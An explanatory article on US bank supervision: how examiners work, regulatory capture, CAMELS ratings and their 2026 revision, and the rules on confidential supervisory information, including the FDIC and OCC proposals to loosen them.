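# Confidential supervisory information and examiner capture in bank supervision

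## How bank supervision works

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks by government officials who can demand private information and judge for themselves what they find. Examiners, who inspect the banks, read a bank's internal reports, question its managers, grade it and tell it what to fix. Nearly all of this happens in private. Supervision differs from regulation, which is the writing of general rules for every bank of a given kind. Examiners check that banks obey the rules, but they may also object to a practice that no rule forbids if they consider it "unsafe or unsound", a phrase from the federal statute that Congress left them to interpret.

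### Why banks have supervisors

The usual explanation starts with deposit insurance. When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors up to a legal limit, so most of them have little reason to ask what the bank is doing with their money. A bank can then take large risks and still raise funds cheaply. Its shareholders keep the profits if the risks pay off, and the insurance fund bears much of the loss if they don't. Economists call this moral hazard. Daniel Tarullo, a law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, names two more sources of it in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*: banks short of cash can borrow from the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, and investors suspect that the government will rescue the largest banks.

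Large depositors and investors without insurance do have something to lose, but they have little information about the bank's risks. A published balance sheet shows what share of a bank's assets consists of commercial property loans, but not how carefully the bank checked the borrowers or what the buildings would fetch today. Bad loans look like good ones for a long time, often until a recession exposes them. A bank can also move its money into a new line of lending almost at once, whereas a manufacturer needs time to switch to a new product.

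Bank failures also spread. A failed bank may leave other banks unpaid, or sell assets in a hurry, which pushes down prices and inflicts losses on every bank that holds the same assets. Depositors may also run from banks that merely resemble it, as they did after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. These costs fall on people other than the bank's shareholders, so the bank has no reason to take them into account. *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner 2020), a research review by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, treats this as the broader justification for supervision. It points out that federal supervision predates federal deposit insurance, so insurance can hardly be the whole reason for it.

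These are reasons to limit the risks banks take, but Tarullo argues that rules alone are not enough. An environmental agency can measure a factory's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but nobody can measure a bank's probability of failure, so a rule capping it at 1%, say, would be unenforceable. Regulators instead set requirements for things they can measure, chiefly capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash, and assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash).

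These are proxies, and a bank can satisfy them while its risk grows. Under the first international capital rules, a bank needed no capital against a promise to lend that lasted up to a year, but did need some against a longer one. Banks then wrote many promises that ran for just under a year. Regulators had presumably expected a mixture that included much shorter, safer commitments, so the banks complied with the rule while taking on more risk than regulators intended. Two supervisors at the New York Fed saw and reported this pattern, which was not visible to the public.

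Hirtle and Kovner describe an economic model by Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend that separates rules from supervision by the type of information each relies on. Rules use "hard" information, such as a capital ratio, which is easy to verify. Supervision uses "soft" information, such as the quality of a bank's risk management, which takes effort to obtain and judgement to assess. Nobody has settled what supervisors should aim for when they make those judgements. Congress has never specified how safe banks should be, Tarullo notes, and they cannot be completely safe, because a bank that took no risk would make no loans. Critics can blame supervisors after almost any bank failure, and it is hard to establish what good supervisors would have done.

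### The agencies and their discretion

Three federal agencies and the states supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and examines national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies, which own banks, and state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The FDIC examines state-chartered banks that have not joined. State banking departments supervise the banks they charter, alongside the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. A large banking group can have several supervisors. For example, the New York Fed oversees Citigroup as a whole, while the OCC oversees its national bank, Citibank.

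Around 2021 the Federal Reserve had about 3,700 professional supervisory staff. The OCC had about 3,500 employees and the FDIC 5,800, though the FDIC's total includes people who manage the insurance fund and wind up failed banks. Tarullo cites an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30%.

This arrangement developed piecemeal. Much of the history that Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta tell in *Private Finance, Public Power* (2025) concerns officials who acquired more discretion than the law had plainly given them. The national banking law of 1863 created the OCC and told it to charter any applicant who met set criteria, but the first Comptroller, Hugh McCulloch, also weighed applicants' character and business prospects. *Bank Supervision and the Lost Century of Federal Administrative Law*, by the legal historian Nicholas Parrillo,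 recounts how his office stretched a power to hire examiners by the day into a permanent corps that judged the general soundness of banks. From the early 1870s, the OCC deferred to bankers for more than three decades. Its main sanction was closing a bank, which was usually too drastic, so later Comptrollers looked for other ways to influence banks. Lawrence Murray, in office from 1908 to 1913, pressured banks by controlling when and how often examiners visited, according to Feinstein's *Introduction to Symposium*. Congress added the Federal Reserve in 1913 and the FDIC in 1933, and later provided penalties short of closure, with cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and wider powers to fine in 1978. In *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025), the transcript of a Brookings event for the book, Conti-Brown describes a recurring pattern in which Congress berates supervisors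 for failing after a crisis, then passes a law that gives them more discretion.

### A year of oversight

Supervision of a small bank still centres on periodic visits, typically one a year. Examiners assess all of the bank's finances and operations as they stand on a single date. They read internal documents, talk to managers and auditors, and check transactions against the bank's own policies.

A very large bank has examiners all year round. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) is the fullest public description of their work. It is an account by New York Fed economists of how their own institution supervised these firms in about 2014 to 2016, and it does not assess whether the work succeeded. In 2014, each of the largest firms supervised from New York had, on average, the equivalent of 12 full-time staff on its dedicated team and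 another 9 specialists in particular risks, such as credit or liquidity. The dedicated teams ranged from 8 to 21 people. These figures cover only Federal Reserve staff; the other agencies responsible for parts of the same group had their own.

Examiners assigned full-time to one large bank are called resident examiners. In the decade before 2014, the New York Fed's teams spent roughly 90% of their hours in offices at the bank. By 2014 the share had fallen to about 55% because the New York Fed was moving them back to its own building, partly to foster their independence. The Federal Reserve also normally moves staff off a firm within five years, and team heads had stayed about 2.3 years on average. One stated purpose of this rotation is to counter any tendency for examiners to adopt the bank's point of view.

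At the start of the year, the supervisory team lists the firm's main risks and plans what to look into. The firm does not see this plan. The team then monitors the firm through reports and meetings. Examiners receive daily, weekly and monthly reports on business lines, risk exposures and internal controls, so many that they read mainly for what has changed. The head of the team meets the chief executive and the directors, financial analysts meet the finance chief, and risk specialists meet the internal auditors and the chief risk officer's staff. Examiners often ask several people the same question because inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

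If the answers about lending to property developers do not match, the team may begin a targeted examination. It sends the bank a letter announcing the examination and requesting information, writes a memo setting out the questions to answer, and tests individual loans. Colleagues at the New York Fed review the findings before the team presents them to the bank at a closing meeting and follows up with a formal report. If the concern extends beyond one bank, examiners can run a horizontal examination, which looks at the same issue across several banks at once.

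When examiners find a weakness, they usually issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a confidential written notice to correct the problem within a stated period, or a matter requiring immediate attention if the problem is more urgent. The bank draws up a plan, the team reviews it, and examiners later check that the fix works and is likely to last. If the bank does too little, supervisors can escalate to an enforcement action. Informal actions, such as a memorandum of understanding signed by both sides, stay confidential. Formal actions, which include cease-and-desist orders and fines, have legal force, and the Federal Reserve publishes most of them. A bank that breaches a formal order may face further fines or a limit on its growth. If a problem is grave enough, supervisors can go straight to a formal order. They also use the year's findings in assigning a confidential rating from 1 (best)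 to 5, which is called CAMELS for banks themselves.

Eisenbach and colleagues report that between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued its largest firms about 1,340 ordinary MRAs, 160 urgent ones, 20 memoranda and similar confidential agreements, and 20 formal actions. The public was likely to hear only of the formal actions, which the other measures outnumbered by roughly 75 to 1. Repairs were also slow. The MRAs closed by the end of that period had taken 1.4 years on average, and about 660 were still open, at an average age of 1.7 years.

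### What capture means

A supervisor may leave a problem open for two years because the bank needs time for a difficult fix, because the supervisor is short of staff, or because it has misjudged how serious the problem is. It may also be doing the bank a favour. That would be capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the firms it oversees at the public's expense.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss argue that people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it, and they propose a demanding test. Whoever alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Showing that banks gained from a decision is not enough, because officials make mistakes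 and sound policy sometimes suits banks. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are more common. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Weak capture reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves the public better off than with no regulation, while strong capture does so much damage that scrapping or replacing the regulation would be better. The first step of their test is especially hard to apply to bank supervision because Congress has never specified how safe banks should be.

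Material capture works through money or career prospects. In 1871 an OCC examiner took a favourable loan from Ocean National Bank in New York and in return ignored the bank's unsound condition. The city's clearing house, an association of banks that lent to its members and so had its own reasons to inspect them, uncovered both the condition and the loan, as Parrillo relates. The modern worry is the revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and the firms it oversees. An examiner who hopes for a job at a bank may favour it without being offered a bribe.

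Cultural capture involves no bargain, and the officials it influences can be sincere. The law professor James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators lean towards the views of people they regard as their own kind, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. Kwak describes a visit in 2010 to a large financial firm by staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for a bank regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak connects the remark with the practice of stationing agency staff inside large firms.

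An anecdote can only illustrate cultural capture, and most of Kwak's other evidence comes from outside regulation. In one experiment he cites, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. Such results make the mechanism believable but do not show how often it changes what an examiner does. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because a person's belief always has several possible explanations. Cultural capture also does not always meet Carpenter and Moss's definition, because a shared outlook can develop without the industry intending it.

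Both kinds of capture should be distinguished from other causes of leniency. One is error, which is hard to establish from results because a reasonable decision under uncertainty can still end badly. Another is lack of resources. The New York teams often had more work than they had time or staff to do, and an examiner who never reviews a file will miss the same bad loans that a captured examiner would ignore.

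Leniency can also be lawful policy. In the 1930s Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Federal Reserve Board, wanted control of all federal bank supervision so that examiners could encourage lending when the economy needed it. President Roosevelt was unpersuaded at first, but he began to change his mind after hearing that examiners were harassing small banks for making the business loans his administration wanted. Leo Crowley, who ran the FDIC and had an insurance fund to protect, thought supervision should restrain risk whatever the state of the economy. American Affairs' *The Politics of Bank Supervision*, a review of Conti-Brown and Vanatta's book, presents this as a real disagreement about what supervision is for, as well as a fight over jurisdiction. If Eccles had won, examiners would at times have gone easier on banks because their superiors thought the public needed the credit, and someone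 reading only the examiners' reports might well have mistaken that policy for capture.

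## CAMELS ratings and what depends on them

An examiner's judgement, whether harsh or lenient, matters most to a bank when it determines the bank's rating. Examiners may cite dozens of faults in a year, but CAMELS summarises the bank's condition in six component ratings and a composite rating, and laws and agency rules attach consequences to those ratings. Supervisors rate more than 8,500 banks, savings associations and credit unions this way, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

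### Six components and a composite

A notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, describes all six components. Five concern the bank's finances. For capital adequacy, examiners ask whether the bank has enough shareholders' money for the risks it runs, so a bank can exceed the legal minimum and still get a 3. For asset quality, they check how many loans have gone bad or probably will, how carefully the bank lends, and whether it has set aside enough to cover the losses. To get a good earnings grade, a bank needs profits that will last and can add to capital, so a one-off gain from selling the head office counts for little.

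Liquidity is the bank's ability to pay what it owes on time without selling assets at a heavy loss or depending on lenders who may stop lending in a panic. Sensitivity to market risk is how much a change in interest rates, exchange rates or commodity prices would hurt earnings or capital. At many banks this risk comes mainly from ordinary lending and deposit-taking, not from trading. For example, a bank that has put its depositors' money into long-term bonds paying 2% is in trouble if it soon has to pay those depositors 4%.

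For the Management grade, examiners judge whether the directors and executives can identify, measure, monitor and control the bank's risks. They look at audits, internal controls, record-keeping and compliance with the law, and at whether one dominant person can overrule everyone else. This grade probably depends more on "soft" information than the other five components do, and most of the current dispute is about this grade.

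A composite rating of 1 means the bank gives supervisors no cause for concern. A 2 means it is fundamentally sound, with moderate weaknesses that call for only an informal response. A 3 means supervisors watch the bank more closely than usual, though they think failure is unlikely. A 4 means failure is a distinct possibility. A 5 means failure is highly probable and the bank needs outside help immediately.

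Examiners set the composite by giving some components more weight than others, depending on the bank, rather than by averaging the component grades. They do this within loose limits. A bank with a composite of 2 should generally have no component worse than 3, and a bank with a composite of 3 should generally have none worse than 4. A bank with a 5 for liquidity and a 1 for everything else would average 1.7, but it might be unable to pay its depositors next week. Under the limits, its composite should be 4 or 5.

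Congress created the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) in 1978 so that the separate agencies would examine institutions by common standards. In 1979 the council recommended a uniform rating with five components, known as CAMEL. In 1996 it added the S, for sensitivity to market risk, put more emphasis on how banks manage risk, and told examiners to take account of each bank's size and complexity. Under the 1996 text, Management receives "special consideration" in the composite rating, on the reasoning that a bank's prospects depend on how well its managers can respond when conditions change.

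### What turns on the grade

Supervisors give a bank's grades to its directors and senior managers but not to depositors or investors. The bank may not share the grades with depositors or investors either, a rule that some critics want to end. Bloomberg Law's *US Regulators Propose Reshaping Secret Bank Ratings Process* (2026) reports that the overall rating determines how much scrutiny a bank faces, what activities it can engage in and how much capital it must hold.

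Enforcement depends most directly on the composite rating. A 3 may lead to formal or informal action, and a 4 usually leads to formal action. Banks with poor ratings also pay more for deposit insurance. For most smaller banks, the FDIC's pricing formula combines financial ratios with a weighted average of the component ratings: Capital and Management (25% each), Asset quality (20%) and the other three (10% each).

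Banks with good grades can also be examined less often. The normal interval is 12 months, but a small, well-capitalised bank can go 18 months if both its composite and its Management grade are 1 or 2. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* that regulators made more banks eligible for the longer interval in September 2026, and that as many as 188 community banks may qualify as a result.

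A bank's expansion depends on whether it is legally "well managed", meaning that its composite rating is 1 or 2 and its Management grade is at least satisfactory. This status can allow the bank or its parent company to enter certain new lines of business without asking permission first. Agencies must also consider a bank's managerial resources when it applies to merge, so a poor grade can hold up an acquisition.

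A downgrade from 2 to 3 can therefore cost a bank much more than fixing the problem its examiner wanted corrected. Bankers have a strong reason to contest the downgrade, and an examiner who dislikes quarrels has a reason not to make it.

### The 2026 revision

On 19 May 2026 the FFIEC proposed the first major revision of CAMELS in 30 years. The proposal keeps the six components and the five grades but deletes the "special consideration" given to Management. Examiners would generally grade Management 3 or worse for weak risk management only if the weakness results in "material financial risk" to the bank. They could still give a 3 to a bank that has unreliable financial reports, has failed to safeguard its assets or has committed significant legal violations.

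Examiners would no longer consider the depth of a bank's management, its succession plans, or its responsiveness to auditors and supervisors when setting the Management grade. Removing responsiveness would affect how supervisors handle slow repairs like those at the large New York firms, where MRAs stayed open for well over a year on average. Supervisors could still escalate to an enforcement action against a slow bank, but they would lose an easy way to lower its Management grade for the delay.

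The composite definitions would change too. A 3 would require less than satisfactory financial performance, inadequate risk management that results in material financial risk, or significant breaches of the law. A 4 would require "deficient" financial performance. Findings by specialist examiners, who review matters such as money-laundering controls and information systems, would affect the rating only if they bore on the bank's financial condition or showed material financial risk or significant breaches of the law. An examiner who considered anything outside the listed factors would have to explain why in writing.

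The agencies' main argument is about the weight of Management, which they concluded from ratings between 2000 and 2025 had been the most influential component in determining composites, particularly in recent years. They want examiners to concentrate more on financial risk and less on policies, procedures and documentation. They also say that unwarranted downgrades may restrict credit, citing a 2017 study by Kupiec and colleagues in which downgraded banks increased their lending much more slowly than others.

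The ratings analysis shows that the Management component has a large influence, but doesn't establish that this influence is excessive. Management should matter a lot if bad management tends to come before bad loans. A better test would be whether banks that examiners marked down for management alone later got into trouble more often than similar banks. The Federal Register notice reports no such comparison. The lending evidence is also ambiguous, because slower lending is harmful if the downgrade was mistaken but part of its purpose if it was deserved.

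The agencies acknowledge that banks may neglect practices that no longer affect their ratings, and that the new ratings may contain less information than the old ones, which have helped predict bank failures better than balance sheets alone. The agencies expect both effects to be modest.

### Reactions to the proposal

Bankers welcomed the proposal but wanted it to go further. Greg Baer, who heads the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, said that Management had carried "undue weight", according to American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul*. Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reports that the industry urged the agencies to set sharper limits on downgrades and perhaps to drop the Management grade entirely. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, also wanted to go further, arguing that the Management grade should stand alone and not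 reflect risks that examiners already measure under other components.

State supervisors supported the proposal with reservations. In a letter of 17 August, the last day for comments, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors and two allied bodies insisted that serious weaknesses in governance, cybersecurity and legal compliance must continue to show in both the Management grade and the composite. CSBS (2026) argues that if examiners identify such problems early, managers can deal with them more effectively, before the problems do significant harm.

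Other critics thought the change dangerous. In a July letter published by Hickenlooper's office (2026), Senators John Hickenlooper and Elizabeth Warren said it could "hamstring bank supervisors and invite more bank failures". In a passage quoted by the risk-management company Starling, they said the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed the need for rigorous evaluation of managers and forward-looking supervision. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argues similarly that less scrutiny of management would leave regulators blind to clear signs of future problems. Alix (2026), in *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp*, reports a more specific worry that banks would cope less well with an IT failure or the sudden departure of a chief executive.

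Supporters and opponents both complained that nobody had defined "material financial risk". Banking Dive found that the comments overwhelmingly asked for more detail about the term. Officials at the Independent Community Bankers of America warned that examiners might apply it unevenly to banks of different sizes. The American Bankers Association also wanted a definition of "significant non-compliance" with the law, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers recommendations for changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026).

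The senators' objection depends on the missing definition. Examiners can downgrade a bank in time to be useful if they may treat a large holding of long-term bonds as a material risk while the bank is still profitable, but not if they have to wait until profits fall. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve vice chair who leads the FFIEC, described the revision as a shift towards "quantitative factors", which gives the critics some reason for concern. A vague threshold also makes capture harder to detect, because although it restrains an examiner who would punish a bank for trivial faults, it gives a lenient examiner a respectable reason for not downgrading a badly run one.

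The FFIEC finalised the revision on 4 December 2026. Its announcement (FFIEC, 2026) describes the final system in general terms and does not list any changes from the May text. The revision is only a recommendation, which each agency has to adopt for itself. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will use the existing system until it adopts a new one (Newsroom America, 2026, *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System*). The OCC and FDIC had already directed examiners towards material financial risks in separate standards that August (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

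### The Federal Reserve's rating for large institutions

CAMELS applies to banks. The Federal Reserve uses a separate system for the largest holding companies, broadly those with $100 billion or more in assets. It grades them on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, but gives no composite rating. The four grades, from best to worst, are "broadly meets expectations", "conditionally meets expectations", "deficient-1" and "deficient-2".

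Until November 2025, a company lost its "well managed" status if it received a single deficient-1 or deficient-2 grade. The Federal Reserve then changed the rule so that a company can keep the status with one deficient-1 grade. It still loses the status if it has two deficient-1 grades or any deficient-2.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* that roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed by June 2026, a sharp increase from 2024. A looser definition of "well managed" would have raised the share even if no bank had improved, so the increase is weak evidence of better management.

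The change also created pressure to revise CAMELS. Bank groups backed the change in August 2025, when it was still a proposal, and urged the agencies to amend CAMELS next so that the change would have "meaningful effect" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). A holding company has full freedom to expand only if its subsidiary banks are also well managed, so a Management grade of 3 at one of those banks could cancel the benefit of the easier rule for the parent.

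### A hypothetical bank with a 3 for Management

A hypothetical bank has $1 billion in assets and plenty of capital. Examiners give it a 2 for everything except Management, which gets a 3 because the bank has no successor for its ageing chief executive and has twice been slow to fix faults that auditors reported. Its grades average 2.17.

Under the current text, the bank's composite rating could be 2 or 3. The limits allow a 2, which is more likely if examiners believe the managers are able and willing to fix the problems. But these managers have twice been slow, and the Management component gets special consideration, so an examiner could defend a 3.

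Under the proposed text, the Management grade would probably improve to 2, because the list of factors would no longer include succession and responsiveness to auditors, and neither fault has yet put the bank at material financial risk. The composite would also be 2.

The same bank might instead have bought many long-term bonds without being able to reliably measure its exposure to interest rates, with its other grades still at 2. If examiners find a material financial risk, Management stays at 3 under the proposed text. The composite is harder to predict. The end of special consideration favours a 2, but the proposed definition of a composite 3 includes inadequate risk management that results in material financial risk, which describes this bank. The FFIEC asked commenters whether examiners should have to give extra justification for a poor Management grade when every other component is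 satisfactory.

| Hypothetical case | Management | Composite | Well managed? | Normal examination interval | Supervisory response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present text, examiners trust managers to fix the faults | 3 | 2 | No | 12 months | Informal and limited |
| Present text, examiners doubt it | 3 | 3 | No | 12 months | Closer supervision, perhaps enforcement |
| Proposed text, no material financial risk | 2 | 2 | Yes | 18 months | Informal and limited |
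| Proposed text, material financial risk | 3 | 2 or 3 | No | 12 months | Depends on the composite |

With a 3 for Management, the bank does not legally count as well managed, whatever its composite rating. That grade also raises the weighted average in the FDIC's premium formula from 2 to 2.25. The new threshold for Management matters more to such a bank than the end of special consideration. Abolishing the Management grade would help it even more. The statute requires a satisfactory grade only "if such rating is given", so without one a composite of 2 would be enough.

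## The secrecy rules and the case for them

A bank whose Management rating falls to 3 may have to give up an acquisition, and it is not allowed to tell its shareholders about the rating. The rating is confidential supervisory information (CSI), a category that covers nearly everything examiners write about a bank and much of what the bank writes back. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2020) notes that these documents are often the most useful source of information about a bank. Congress requires some of the secrecy, but the agencies wrote most of the detailed rules, and two agencies now propose to loosen theirs.

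### What counts as CSI

The three federal agencies define CSI separately, but their definitions overlap heavily. The Federal Reserve's definition, in *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (eCFR), covers information that the Federal Reserve creates or obtains in supervising, investigating or disciplining a bank, and anything derived from that information. The FDIC has similar restrictions on what it calls confidential information. The OCC uses a wider label, "non-public OCC information", and wants to make CSI a subcategory with its own rules. Confidential information about the OCC's own finances, for instance, is non-public but isn't CSI (OCC, 2026).

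A document's status can depend on whose copy it is. A business plan on a bank's own computers belongs to the bank, which may show it to anyone. If the bank gives examiners a copy, that copy is CSI, while the original remains an ordinary business document. The Federal Reserve already treats documents this way, and the FDIC and OCC proposals contain similar language.

| Document | Bank's copy | Agency's copy |
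|---|---|---|
| Board memo on a new line of lending, written for the bank's own use | Not CSI | CSI |
| The same memo with a paragraph describing an MRA | That paragraph is CSI | CSI |
| Letter answering examiners' questions | CSI | CSI |
| CAMELS rating | CSI | CSI |
| MRA | CSI | CSI |
| Final order that the law requires the agency to publish | Public | Public |

It is harder to tell whether some documents are confidential supervisory information (CSI). For example, examiners might criticise a bank's lending checks, and the bank might then write a new lending manual that doesn't mention the criticism. In 2019 a commenter asked the Federal Reserve to clarify that such "business as usual" documents are not CSI. The Federal Reserve declined, preferring that each bank settle doubtful cases with its supervisors. A cautious bank will probably treat the manual as confidential.

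The Federal Reserve regards all CSI as its own property, including the copies in a bank's files. Ownership matters because a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 641, makes it a crime to steal government records or other government "things of value", or to knowingly convert them to one's own use. When the Federal Reserve revised its rules in 2020, it said that accidental disclosures would not be crimes and cited court decisions to support prosecuting deliberate ones. In one of those decisions, *United States v. Blaszczak*, a federal appeals court in New York upheld convictions over leaked government plans to change medical payment rates, but in 2022 it reversed itself and held that such plans were not a "thing of value" under the statute. It is now unclear how a court would treat a leaked CAMELS rating.

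The agencies can punish a leak without a prosecutor. They can fine banks and individuals and bar people from the industry. In 2016, the Federal Reserve fined Goldman Sachs for misusing confidential supervisory information.

### Freedom of information and the courts

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a federal agency must give its records to anyone who asks unless an exemption applies. Exemption 8 covers information in or related to examination, operating or condition reports that a bank supervisor prepares or uses. In *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978), the federal appeals court in Washington read the exemption broadly, finding that Congress wanted to prevent runs on banks that examiners had criticised frankly and to protect the working relationship between banks and supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) treats an examination report as confidential supervisory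 information even after the bank has closed.

Exemption 8 allows an agency to withhold a report but does not require it to. Another statute lets the Federal Reserve disclose examination reports to any person it considers proper. Without new legislation, the agencies could probably publish much more than they do now, although privacy and trade-secret laws would still protect details such as borrowers' names. The Federal Reserve's policy is to refuse disclosure to anyone outside its listed groups unless that person shows a "substantial need" that outweighs the need for confidentiality.

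When people suing a bank ask a court to order disclosure, the agencies invoke the bank examination privilege, their qualified right to withhold supervisory opinions and deliberations from litigants. The leading decision is *In re Subpoena Served upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992), from the federal appeals court in Washington. Shareholders of Fleet/Norstar, a New England banking group, had sued over alleged securities fraud and demanded supervisory documents from the OCC and the Federal Reserve. The court justified the privilege on the grounds that supervision is a continuing exchange of comments and responses between examiners and the bank, and that its success depends on how well the two sides communicate.

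The court also limited the privilege, which protects the agency's opinions and recommendations and the bank's replies to them, but not purely factual material. One paragraph of a report may contain both fact and opinion, such as an examiner's count of overdue loans and the examiner's view that managers ignored them. A judge can order the release of even opinions for good cause, after weighing how relevant they are, whether other evidence would suffice, how serious the case is, the government's role in it, and whether disclosure would make officials timid in future.

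The privilege belongs to the agency, so a bank cannot waive it. But in *In re Bankers Trust* (1995), another appeals court held that the Federal Reserve could not use its regulations to make a bank disobey a court's order to produce documents, because Congress had not given it that power. Even when a litigant obtains CSI, the public seldom sees it, because the Federal Reserve generally allows its use in private lawsuits only under a protective order that requires the parties to file it under seal.

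### What a listed bank may tell investors

Securities law requires publicly traded companies to tell investors about many things that affect the value of their shares, and a downgrade in a bank's CAMELS rating from 2 to 4 would affect it a great deal. But in 2005 the three agencies told banks that the law prohibited them from disclosing their ratings to unrelated third parties without written permission, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Navigating the Complexities of CSI*. In 2013, Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules* described restrictions that also barred disclosure to insurers who cover a bank's directors against lawsuits.

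A bank's managers can disclose facts the bank knows independently of its examiners, such as that borrowers have stopped paying or that cash is short. They can also announce that an acquisition is off, but they can't say that examiners consider the bank badly run. Investors therefore learn about a problem when the managers recognise it, which may be long after the examiners did.

The ban applies to good ratings too, which makes it more effective. If banks could publish their ratings, those with a 1 would do so, and investors would suspect every bank that stayed silent. Banks with a 2 would then have to publish to distinguish themselves from banks with a 3, and so on down the scale. Because no bank may publish its rating, investors can infer nothing from a bank's silence.

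### The 2020 rule and the 2026 proposals

The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), which took effect that October, dropped the requirement that banks get permission before showing CSI to consultants, contractors and similar service providers. The bank must have a written contract that protects the information and keep a record of what it shares. Banks may also give CSI to their own and their affiliates' staff when "necessary or appropriate for business purposes", and to outside lawyers and auditors who need it for their work.

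The Federal Reserve refused several requests for wider disclosure. Commenters wanted banks to be able to disclose CSI where securities law seemed to require it, and to show it to merger partners. The Federal Reserve replied that all the supervisory agencies should settle those questions consistently. Some commenters also wanted banks in the same horizontal examination to be able to compare results. The Federal Reserve feared that competitors would misuse market-sensitive information, and that one bank would wrongly apply advice meant for another.

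The FDIC's current rule is the strictest. Read literally, it requires a bank to get permission even to show CSI to its outside lawyer, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026). The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), a proposal published on 30 June, acknowledges that officials routinely approve many of these requests and that requiring approval in such cases seems to serve no significant purpose. The OCC published its own proposal on 5 August. Bank Director's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that the heads of both agencies had called for change, as had Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve and Senator Bill Hagerty.

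The following table compares who could receive CSI from a bank without an agency's approval. Under both proposals, most outside recipients would have to sign a confidentiality agreement that the agency could enforce in court.

| Recipient | Federal Reserve rule in force | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside lawyers and auditors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
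| Other service providers | Yes, under contract | Yes, including many financial technology firms | Yes, if incorporated in the US |
| Future senior executives | No | After a job offer | From the interview stage, one candidate at a time |
| Possible merger partners | No | Up to three in five years, insured banks only | Up to three |
| Universities, think-tanks and trade associations | No | Undecided; the FDIC asked for comments | Yes, to compile anonymised data |
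| Depositors, investors and the press | No | Only material at least 25 years old | Only material at least 25 years old |

Nearly all the new recipients do business with the bank, own it, or might buy it or work for it. A company considering acquiring a bank could read its examination report, but someone looking to buy a hundred shares could not. Hagerty had asked the agencies to let banks show CSI in confidence to members of Congress, but neither proposal lists them as recipients.

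The public would gain in two ways. The FDIC and the OCC both think the reasons for secrecy have mostly lapsed after 25 years. The FDIC would let banks disclose papers of that age, subject to privacy and trade-secret law, and the OCC would release them on request unless it had good cause to refuse. This would help historians more than depositors. The OCC would also let banks give CSI to non-profit bodies that combine the data and remove the names. A university could use the data to publish research on supervision, and a trade association could use it to argue that examiners treat its members unfairly. Banks would choose whether to take part, so the published figures might overrepresent those with the most complaints.

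The OCC acknowledges that sharing CSI with merger partners could give a bank a new reason to press its examiners for a better rating, because a buyer could make the deal conditional on one. The OCC would therefore require the buyer to agree in writing not to mention CSI in any contract with the bank. This would keep such conditions out of the contract, but a buyer who dislikes an examination report can still abandon the deal, and both the bank and its examiners will know that.

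The OCC would also delete its rule's reference to criminal penalties, which it says has deterred banks from even asking permission to share. It could still refer cases to the Justice Department but expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. The FDIC proposes nothing similar, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). The OCC's civil penalties would remain, according to Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* (2026), and banks might need to be more vigilant because they, rather than the OCC, would decide whom to trust.

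Comments on both proposals closed on 5 October 2026, and neither agency appears to have issued a final rule by early December. The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own rules in January (ABA Banking Journal, *Bowman*, 2026). Until all three agencies agree, a bank with more than one supervisor has to sort its documents by which agency owns them. State supervisors have told the FDIC that banks could mistake state CSI for the FDIC's and release it in error, and have asked for wording to prevent this (CSBS, 2026).

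### Candour from banks

The agencies defend secrecy mainly as a way of getting banks to talk. Suppose a bank's risk managers suspect that one trading desk is hiding losses. They can describe their suspicions in a memo and show it to the examiners, who may have seen the same pattern elsewhere and know what to ask next. If the memo might end up in a newspaper, the managers will write it blandly or not at all. The examiners then lose the early warning, and the bank's own directors may lose it too.

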